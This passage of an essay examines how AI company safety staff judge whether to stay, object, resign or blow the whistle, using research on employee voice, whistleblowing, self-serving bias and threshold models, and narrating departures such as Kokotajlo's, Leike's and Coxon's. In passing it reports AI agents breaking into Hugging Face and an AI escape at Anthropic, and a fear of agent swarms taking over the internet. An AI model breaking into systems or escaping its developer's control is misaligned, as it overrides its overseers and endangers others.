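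Some invented figures show why the trap of waiting is tempting. Suppose a researcher who objects today has a 10% chance of changing a decision, but keeping quiet would build enough goodwill for a 30% chance of changing a later decision that matters twice as much. Waiting looks six times as valuable. But the researcher must still have access when the later decision comes, and must then speak instead of waiting again. If each of those has a 40% chance, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 6, or 0.96 times as much as speaking now. For someone who has already postponed several objections, the chance of speaking next time is probably much lower than 40%.

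Officials also used doubters to calm the government's critics, which they did well because they had doubts of their own. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter with long experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, answering letters and meeting delegations of angry clergymen and academics. Thomson had to write a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to end the title with a question mark.

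A safety researcher faces a similar risk when the company starts to value the researcher's conversations with worried journalists, officials and recruits more than the research. These conversations feel important and often impress the audience, but the researcher spends them defending decisions that somebody else made.

Thomson's essay is one participant's recollection, and he could not compare the government he described with a similar one that had no tame dissenters. He conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. He also blamed exhaustion, wishful thinking and the earlier removal of experts on Asia. His essay is good evidence that capable people can mistake being heard for having influence, but it can't show how often they do.

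### What research on employee voice adds

Experiments support part of Thomson's account, showing that being heard can satisfy people even when they know it makes no difference. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and let some of them comment on the goal they had to meet. Some commented before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, when their comments could not change it. Those who spoke beforehand judged the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than students who had no chance to speak.

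Employees also often keep concerns to themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Morrison, a management professor at New York University, has since written several reviews of research on speaking up at work. She writes that people mainly weigh whether speaking up will do any good and whether it will be safe. The 2003 sample was small and came from ordinary workplaces, but both questions are serious at a company that has just dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

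Managers can make speaking up more likely. In a 2007 study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain, James Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees offered more suggestions for improvement when their managers seemed open to them. The link was strongest among the best performers. *Quitting Before Leaving*, a 2008 paper by Burris, Detert and Dan Chiaburu, examined why poor leadership goes with silence. It found that employees who had mentally detached themselves from the organisation spoke up less, and that this detachment explained the link between leadership and speaking up better than a lack of attachment did.

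That finding complicates the argument for staying under a distrusted leader. The argument assumes that the person will keep objecting, but distrust tends to make people withdraw while keeping their jobs. Hirschman expected the possibility of leaving to strengthen voice, whereas these results suggest that people who are already close to leaving may stop objecting. Both can be true, because a credible threat to leave helps only people who still care enough to use it.

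In a field study and experiments, Burris (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who offered supportive suggestions, and were less willing to endorse their ideas. Safety staff mostly have to challenge existing practice, so they may learn to raise small, welcome points and hold back the rest. They would then get more suggestions accepted but have less effect on the decisions that worry them.

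Most of this research measures whether people speak up or what managers think of them, and much less of it tracks whether their suggestions changed the organisation. Restaurant staff also differ from scientists whom competitors want to hire. The studies are therefore better at explaining how people's sense of their influence can differ from their actual influence than at predicting how much influence a given researcher has.

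### Signs of real influence

An employee can look for evidence that does not depend on how meetings feel.

| What to check | Suggests real influence | Suggests only the feeling of it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Managers drop something they wanted to do | Managers praise the objection and go ahead |
| Resources | Computing power and staff arrive by a set date | Leaders announce a large total with no schedule |
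| Launches | A release waits, at a cost, for a safety reason | A release waits because the product is unfinished |
| Access | Staff see test results in time to object | Staff get a briefing after the decision |
| Daily work | Testing models and fixing faults | Reassuring worried outsiders |

By these standards, Astra is a fairly strong sign, the Illinois bill is a moderate one, and the June statement about the super PAC is a weak one. Superalignment's leaders had reason to worry as soon as managers began refusing requests for chips, well before the team closed.

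A written record is a better guide than memory to how much an employee influences the company, because people remember the objections that worked. Before objecting, the employee writes down what the company plans to do and what it would have to give up to change the plan, and afterwards writes down what happened. The record should include requests that managers ignored and objections the employee decided not to raise. A long list of postponed objections is the clearest sign of the effectiveness trap.

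The record also needs a comparison, since companies change plans for many reasons. Suppose a company changes 6 of the 20 plans a researcher objects to, and 4 of 20 similar plans that nobody objects to. The objections then account for about 2 of the 6 changes. The two sets of plans will never match exactly, and one prevented disaster could matter more than 20 small changes. Even so, a researcher who after two years cannot name one costly decision that went differently has some evidence that the job gives them little influence. Deciding at the start what record would justify staying makes it harder to lower the standard later.

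## What resignations and whistleblowing achieve

Critics such as Elmore think a researcher with little influence inside a company would do more good by leaving. Leaving has to be judged the same way as staying, by whether anyone can name a decision it changed.

### Research on whistleblowing

According to the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence*, the most frequently used definition of whistleblowing comes from the American management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. In 1985 they defined it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people or bodies who may be able to act. The practice need not be a crime, and the recipient can be a manager, a regulator or a newspaper, so Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors counts. A resignation counts only if the person also discloses such practices.

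Near and Miceli later called whistleblowing effective if the reported practice stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), they complained that research on what makes it succeed was "woefully absent", but they expected it to work best when the whistleblower is credible, the evidence is clear and the organisation does not depend on the practice. The last condition suggests that AI staff will find it harder to stop a company building more capable models, which it depends on, than to get a bad contract clause removed.

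Miceli and Near surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations for *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985). Employees who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. In *A Word to the Wise* (2009), Miceli, Near and Dworkin write that most people who see wrongdoing stay silent, often because they expect nothing to change, and that they are often right. Threats of retaliation deterred fewer people than managers might hope, and led some to go to journalists or other outsiders.

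*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Facts about the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. This gives researchers who feel certain they would speak up a reason to be a little less certain. The workplace seemed to be the best predictor of retaliation, so a company's treatment of earlier critics may be a better guide to the danger than a researcher's own standing.

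The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

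The 82% is only about 14 people out of 17, because the sample included 27 employee whistleblowers and about ten of them hid their identity.

Money clearly encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where such cases are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

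*Clean as a whistle* (2019), a much larger survey of ordinary workplaces by A. J. Brown and colleagues, found less retaliation. It covered 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. Of the 5,055 who had reported wrongdoing, 42% felt that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Ordinary employees said that at least 41% of their reports led to some positive change. Workplaces in general probably do worse, since most of the organisations surveyed already took whistleblowing seriously.

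Reports that mixed a public concern with a personal grievance had the worst outcomes. Managers and compliance staff themselves said 54% of the people who made these reports were mistreated. Brown suggests managers can mistake a mixed report for a mere workplace complaint. Safety staff are likely to face this problem, because a researcher who says the company is neglecting a danger is often also asking for more computing power or staff for their own team.

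All these findings transfer poorly to AI, and those on fraud most of all. Fraud is illegal, usually leaves records and has victims who can sue, so an employee with the right documents gives the authorities a reason to act. A company that trains a dangerous model may not be breaking any law. The harm is a prediction, experts dispute its size, and the evidence may be a test result that only specialists understand. There is also no stolen money from which to pay the whistleblower a reward. The studies look mostly at wrongdoing that has already happened, whereas an AI whistleblower wants to prevent something that may never happen.

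Retaliation also affects AI researchers differently. An accountant who exposes a fraud may never work in the industry again, while a dismissed AI researcher can usually find a job with a rival but may lose shares worth many years' salary.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Under its exit papers, he could lose his vested shares if he refused. He refused, even though he valued the shares at about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

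Nothing changed until the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox the following month. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents with such terms and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and that it would release them from the promise unless it had made the same promise in return.

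This was a success by Near and Miceli's standard. The documents were clear, anybody could see what was wrong with them, and OpenAI could give up the practice with almost no harm to its business. Piper also needed other former employees and their documents, but Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much made the story hard to dismiss. More people could speak about OpenAI afterward, but this did not change how the company built or tested its models.

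### Leike's criticism and "A Right to Warn"

Jan Leike resigned in the week that Piper's first article appeared. His complaint that safety had lost out to products was harder to satisfy. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and less than two weeks later the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included him. He left the committee that September, and it became the independent body that can now halt a release.

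The committee is the most substantial change to follow Leike's departure, and he may deserve some credit for it. But OpenAI had also recently begun training a new flagship model and was already under heavy criticism. OpenAI did not revive the Superalignment team, and public criticism, like the team's earlier private requests, failed to get anyone the computing power the company had promised.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six did not give their names. Kokotajlo signed, as did Neel Nanda, who a year later declined to call for a ban on superintelligence. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were perfectly legal. They asked companies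 to accept four principles:

- They would not stop people from criticising them over risks, or punish people who did.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

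Companies adopted the less demanding parts of the principles. OpenAI, which had already dropped its non-disparagement agreements, published a policy on raising concerns that October and pointed staff to an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised the same month that staff could anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Neither company accepted the fourth principle, which would have let employees decide when the company's procedures had failed.

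That refusal is understandable, because a company can't easily promise to tolerate leaks whenever an employee thinks they are justified. Some employees will be wrong, and some secrets could help a hostile government. But the letter had also suggested creating an independent recipient that staff trusted enough to make leaks unnecessary. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that the company and its staff still had no shared understanding of what staff could tell such outsiders.

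### The departures of February 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes several departures from AI companies in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in The New York Times that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but she feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Two co-founders of xAI also left that week, at least publicly on friendly terms, and did not present their exits as protests.

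Sharma's letter did not name a decision that Anthropic could reverse. He wrote that people there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", but he saw the same thing in himself and in society at large, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*. That month, Anthropic removed what the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* called a core safety commitment. Hitzig's objection to advertising was much more specific, but advertising was a source of revenue, so OpenAI would have had to give up far more to satisfy her than it had over Kokotajlo's shares.

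Tech Brew doubted that anyone would slow the industry by gesturing "vaguely at existential concerns" on X and then disappearing. Miceli, Near and Dworkin cite similar, older advice that potential whistleblowers should ask whether they can specify the wrongdoing. The criticism is fair to Sharma if he was trying to change Anthropic, but he may only have wanted to explain why he was leaving.

### The reaction to Coxon's resignation

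Seven months later, Jacob Coxon gave a warning nearly as general as Sharma's, but it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

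Amodei also made a verifiable promise that Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, to monitor its safety practices. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

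#### Why Coxon cannot have all the credit

AI companies and their staff were already discussing slower development before Coxon left. In June Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down collectively, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* noted that month. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed an escape of its own at about the same time. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. More than a thousand AI staff, including Amodei, then asked for a way to pace development. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

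Berkowitz wrote that Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon, and noted that it discussed the Hugging Face attack. Amodei could have been planning the essay for weeks. But the outcry over Coxon gave him a reason to publish it then, and his competitors a reason to answer within hours.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that earlier warnings had failed to catch on, but that the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had since made people more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that safety campaigners had helped spread the posts, but he thought nobody had expected them to spread so far.

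The events of 2026 allow a crude comparison.

| | Before the summer's break-outs | After them |
|---|---|---|
| No resignation that drew mass attention | Anthropic proposed a collective slowdown | Companies paused some evaluations, staff issued a joint statement and OpenAI slowed Astra |
| Resignations that drew wide attention | Sharma and Hitzig left, and the companies made no clear concession | Coxon left, and rival chief executives called for a slowdown |

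The pattern suggests that the resignation and the incidents mattered more together than either would have alone. One case in each box can't prove that, especially since Coxon reached a far bigger audience than Sharma or Hitzig. Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executives had a 30% chance of making their joint call that month without Coxon and a 60% chance with him. His resignation would then have doubled the chance, but given that they made the call, there would still be a 50% chance that they would have made it without him.

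Dyck and colleagues met the same difficulty with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. After reading the coverage, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive many people remember as the whistleblower. They did so because her disclosures added detail to a scandal that was already breaking.

The attack on Hugging Face was evidence of what AI agents could do, but such incidents could not show whether the people building them were truly frightened or were exaggerating to make their products sound powerful. Coxon's resignation was some evidence that the fear was real, because he left before his shares vested and so removed the usual reason to doubt him. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

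#### What the companies did next

ABC News listed competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to acting on the joint call. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety reported Coxon's resignation and the release of GPT-6 Astra in the same mid-September issue, so OpenAI was launching a new flagship model at about the time that Altman endorsed a slower pace.

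By the end of September, companies were discussing whether to audit one another, and the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. In October, six companies signed an accord with the White House. Each of these developments had causes besides Coxon, and the accord's value depends on its terms and the signatories' willingness to keep to them.

OpenAI's promise about evaluators is the easiest to check. In their October letter, Korbak and his colleagues were still asking the company to bring in the auditors Altman had promised nearly a month earlier, which suggests that the access had not properly begun.

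### Rotblat's quiet exit

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without publicity. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained that he had seen joining as the lesser evil because he thought the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up its own attempt, so he asked to go home to Britain.

Security officers at Los Alamos had a file accusing the physicist Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb less than seven months later.

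Rotblat's exit cleared his conscience but had no visible effect on the bomb, and secrecy is one likely reason. Colleagues who had joined out of the same fear of Germany never heard that he now thought the fear was out of date. Rotblat later wrote that some had wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives or feared for their careers. If he had been free to explain himself, a few might have followed, though it is hard to believe they could have stopped a wartime project on that scale.

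His influence came later and lasted much longer. He helped launch the Russell–Einstein manifesto against nuclear war in 1955 and then the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. A quiet resignation can therefore lead to useful work, though anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years may not have decades to do it.

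Rotblat also noticed when his original reason no longer applied, which is hard for people who have built their careers around such a reason. A researcher who works at an AI company because a less careful competitor would otherwise win can do the same by regularly asking whether that competitor is still competing and still less careful.

### What the law protects

Coxon and Kokotajlo could speak publicly because they had left their jobs and revealed no technical secrets. An employee who wants to disclose a hidden danger and keep their job needs legal protection, and the main rules differ widely.

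| | Whom it covers | Who may receive the report | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
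| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people with authority inside the company | Breaches of federal law, weak security, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| European Union whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former workers | The company or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |

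SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in "A Right to Warn", because it covers dangers that may be legal. But it sets a high bar by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

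The federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced it with support from both parties. Successful claimants could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

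Kokotajlo and the others who spoke out in 2024 helped put whistleblower protection on lawmakers' agenda, which may prove to be their most lasting achievement. They had more success in changing who may speak about dangerous AI than in changing what companies build.

The European directive protects people who report breaches of law, but not those who report dangers that break no law. This limit matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. The directive also protects someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, though someone who works in San Francisco probably cannot rely on the directive at all.

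### Disclosures that remain unprotected

SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or posts evidence online, however serious the danger. American lawmakers have long been wary of such disclosures. In 2009 Miceli and colleagues noted that no US state law named the media as a proper recipient of a whistleblower's report. Similarly, a federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to people who publish them.

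Outside evaluators are not on California's list either. Korbak and Balesni worked on safety and might well have qualified for protection if they had gone to the attorney general. The act does not protect staff who tell a nonprofit like METR, so those who speak to evaluators depend on the company's permission. If OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators work in their offices, the companies could fix this by stating in writing that staff may tell the evaluators anything relevant to safety.

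SB 53 would probably not have covered Coxon even if he had stayed and reported to the attorney general, because his job was to make models more capable. Yet engineers in such jobs may be the first to see a model do something alarming. The act also gives little protection to someone who thinks a chief executive is dishonest, or that the whole industry is moving too fast. Most of Sutskever's memo was about Altman's honesty and his treatment of other executives. A similar memo today would be covered only where it tied that conduct to a specific danger or a breach of the act.

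The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report that a publicly traded company has misled its investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them between 10% and 30% of any large penalty. As Anthropic goes public, a false statement to investors about safety could become the kind of fraud that Dyck and his colleagues studied, but a true statement about a dangerous model would not.

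Legal protection may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Miceli and colleagues judged that laws against retaliation had not been very effective, and whistleblowers had won few of the early cases under Sarbanes–Oxley. They thought lawmakers would achieve more by encouraging organisations to correct wrongdoing, and punishing those that ignore whistleblowers, than by concentrating on protection from retaliation. SB 53 is too new to know whether it works better. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports AI employees make under it, which should at least show whether anyone is using it.

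## How money and colleagues affect the judgement

Legal protection only helps people who have concluded that something is wrong, and safety staff often stand to lose money and friendships if they reach that conclusion. Accepting the lesser-evil argument usually means keeping the job, backing the leader and staying on good terms with colleagues. The argument may be correct, but people who gain from accepting it have reason to check it more carefully than usual.

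### The money at stake

A month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company was negotiating a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. Fortune (2023) reported that the price would value OpenAI at $86 billion. When the board acted, the sale was in its final stages and could have closed within weeks. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reports that by the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell expected no sale or a lower price.

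Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase of employees' shares, was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return but had not yet sent the money, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees, and Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Signatories therefore had little reason to fear unemployment, but they could lose much of the value of their shares. Altman came back, and the sale went through at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

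This evidence doesn't show that employees signed for the money, because someone who only wanted to save OpenAI would also have signed. The company's survival and the value of its shares depended on the same event, so even an honest signatory might struggle to say which mattered more.

Sutskever had far more money at stake than most. He testified that his shares were worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion six months later, Reuters reported. WIRED put the value of OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, so he held about 0.8% of it. The same fraction would have been worth roughly $700 million at the 2023 price. He denied that the money influenced his change of sides, and his earlier vote for the dismissal, which put that money at risk, supports his denial.

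Vesting gives employees a more ordinary reason to stay. A researcher whose $4 million of shares vest evenly over four years gives up about $83,000 for every month they leave early. That amount grows as the company becomes more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Fortune reported that by September the company was planning to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, unvested shares worth $3 million in February would be worth about $16 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

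Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, but savings can make it easier to leave. In February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Someone who has sold enough to live on can resign without worrying about the mortgage.

### An experiment on self-serving judgement

Experiments on lawsuits show that being given a side can distort people's predictions, even when they are trying to be accurate. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) randomly assigned 98 business students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a case where the plaintiff wanted $100,000 over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other side had too.

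Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after seeing the same material. Students earned money or points towards their grade if they came close, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The result also affected the students' grades.

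Half the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the list, plaintiffs expected a far larger award from the judge than defendants did, even though the roles had been assigned at random. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had found that just telling participants about this bias did not reduce it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

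A 1995 version of the experiment tested whether the bias arises while people are reading the evidence. Some students learned their roles before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions (Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006). Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached fewer settlements. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the study in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses even favoured there being no effect. The bias is probably real, but the $21,783 figure is not a reliable guide to its usual size.

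A safety researcher judging a lesser-evil argument has to estimate three uncertain quantities, and bias can affect each one: how much supporting the leader lowers the chance of the worse outcome, how much extra harm that outcome would do, and how much harm the support itself does. Suppose an impartial observer would put these at 0.2, 2 and 0.6. The benefit of support is the product of the first two, 0.4, which is less than the harm, so the observer would refuse. Now suppose a researcher who owns shares in the company overestimates the first two by a fifth and underestimates the third by a fifth. None of these estimates looks unreasonable on its own, but together they give a benefit of 0.58 against a harm of 0.48, so the researcher decides to support the leader.

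The students had little at stake and no colleagues to disappoint, so the experiment can't show how biased AI staff are. Real stakes may make the bias harder to correct. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe a study in which practising lawyers considered the weaknesses of their own cases and remained as overconfident as before. In their own experiment, with 468 law students, the exercise reduced bias in predictions about the judge but not in opinions about what settlement was fair. If safety staff are similar, they may find it easier to correct their forecast of where colleagues would go than their belief that supporting the leader is morally acceptable.

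### Whether a motive refutes an argument

Having a motive to believe something does not make the belief false. If OpenAI's staff would have moved to Microsoft, Campbell's reason for signing was equally good whether or not she owned shares. Her critics would still have to show that the move was unlikely, or that it would have done less harm than she thought.

An employee's motives matter more when an argument relies on their word, as when they say that the leaders are more careful in private than they appear. Musk's lawyers wanted the court to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his shares, WIRED reported. The judge refused but gave lawyers on both sides extra freedom in questioning him. Closer questioning is a sensible way to treat well-paid insiders in general, since it tests their evidence without dismissing it.

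Commenters argued about the influence of money when Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. One thought that wealth should not sway anybody who believed the world was in danger, because money is no use after a catastrophe. Another replied that a particular decision rarely has obvious consequences for humanity's survival, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are ambiguous. The bargaining experiments support the second commenter, because the students' guesses favoured their own side even though they had good reason to guess correctly.

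Critics outside the companies have incentives too. Alarming claims attract the donations and attention that campaigners need, and Coxon still owned shares in one of the two companies he accused. Other outsiders have a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic's employees plan to give away billions of dollars, and Transformer expects much of it to go to nonprofits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety work. A nonprofit hoping for some of that money gains if Anthropic's shares rise, even if nobody there owns any.

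### How signatures spread

People often decide whether to sign something by looking at how many others have signed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. He expected teachers without permanent posts to have higher thresholds than those with them.

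In a hypothetical example, ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter. The first will sign even if nobody else does, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first signature leads the second person to sign, those two signatures lead the third to sign, and eventually all ten sign.

If the second person's threshold rises from one to two, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter stops at one.

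| Signatures so far | People willing to have signed, original group | People willing to have signed, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

In general, if *F*(*r*) is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower, then *r* signatures in one round lead to *F*(*r*) in the next. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which happens at ten signatures in the original group and at one in the changed group, although the average threshold rose only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider would probably call the first group united and the second indifferent. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

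The changed group would also reach ten signatures if an organiser persuaded one more person to sign early. A well-known early signatory such as Sutskever can therefore matter far more than one of 747 names normally would, especially if some people are waiting for a particular colleague to sign rather than for a certain number of signatures.

Before the letter came out, many OpenAI employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several of them with heart emojis, the South China Morning Post reported. Posting was an easier first step than threatening to resign, and it showed undecided colleagues that they would not be alone if they signed.

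Granovetter's model assumes that people's thresholds stay fixed and that everyone can see how many others have joined. In a real crisis, thresholds change as news arrives. Microsoft's job offer probably lowered many of them at once by making it less risky to threaten to leave. The model alone therefore can't explain why the letter succeeded, but it does show that nearly everyone can sign without nearly everyone agreeing.

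### Hidden doubts

Granovetter did not try to explain why people have the thresholds they do. The economist Timur Kuran offered one explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a theory of why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He distinguished people's public preferences from their private ones, the positions they would take in a secret ballot. He used the term "preference falsification" for cases where the two differ.

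In Kuran's model, people weigh the social rewards of each side against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. A side's rewards grow with the number of people already on it. People ignore their own effect on the result because it is so small. That assumption fits most of the people who signed the OpenAI letter, since one more name among hundreds was very unlikely to change the board's decision.

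A simplified version shows how doubters end up signing. Let *a* be the share of staff who have signed. Signing brings 10 × *a* units of goodwill, refusing brings 10 × (1 − *a*), and signing against one's own opinion costs *k*. A doubter signs when

10 × *a* − *k* > 10 × (1 − *a*).

Someone with mild doubts (*k* = 2) signs once more than 60% of colleagues have. The threshold rises to 80% when *k* is 6 and to 95% when *k* is 9. Only people with stronger objections than that would still be refusing when OpenAI's letter reached 97%.

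Kuran thought that hidden opposition could make a government look secure until a small shock showed people how many others shared their doubts. In *Now out of Never*, he later applied this theory to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments, arguing that people who hid their dislike of the regimes had misled everyone, including themselves. An AI company is much easier to leave than East Germany was, so its doubters have less need to pretend. But they can also misjudge one another, and a researcher who signs reluctantly makes the next reluctant colleague feel more alone.

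A near-unanimous letter is therefore very weak evidence of how many people privately trust the leader. If half of a company's staff trust the leader, and 99% of them sign along with 95% of the rest, the letter gets 97% support. The chance that a given signatory trusts the leader is then about 51%, barely above the 50% for staff as a whole. An observer would learn more from refusals, since five out of six people who did not sign would be doubters, unless some were away.

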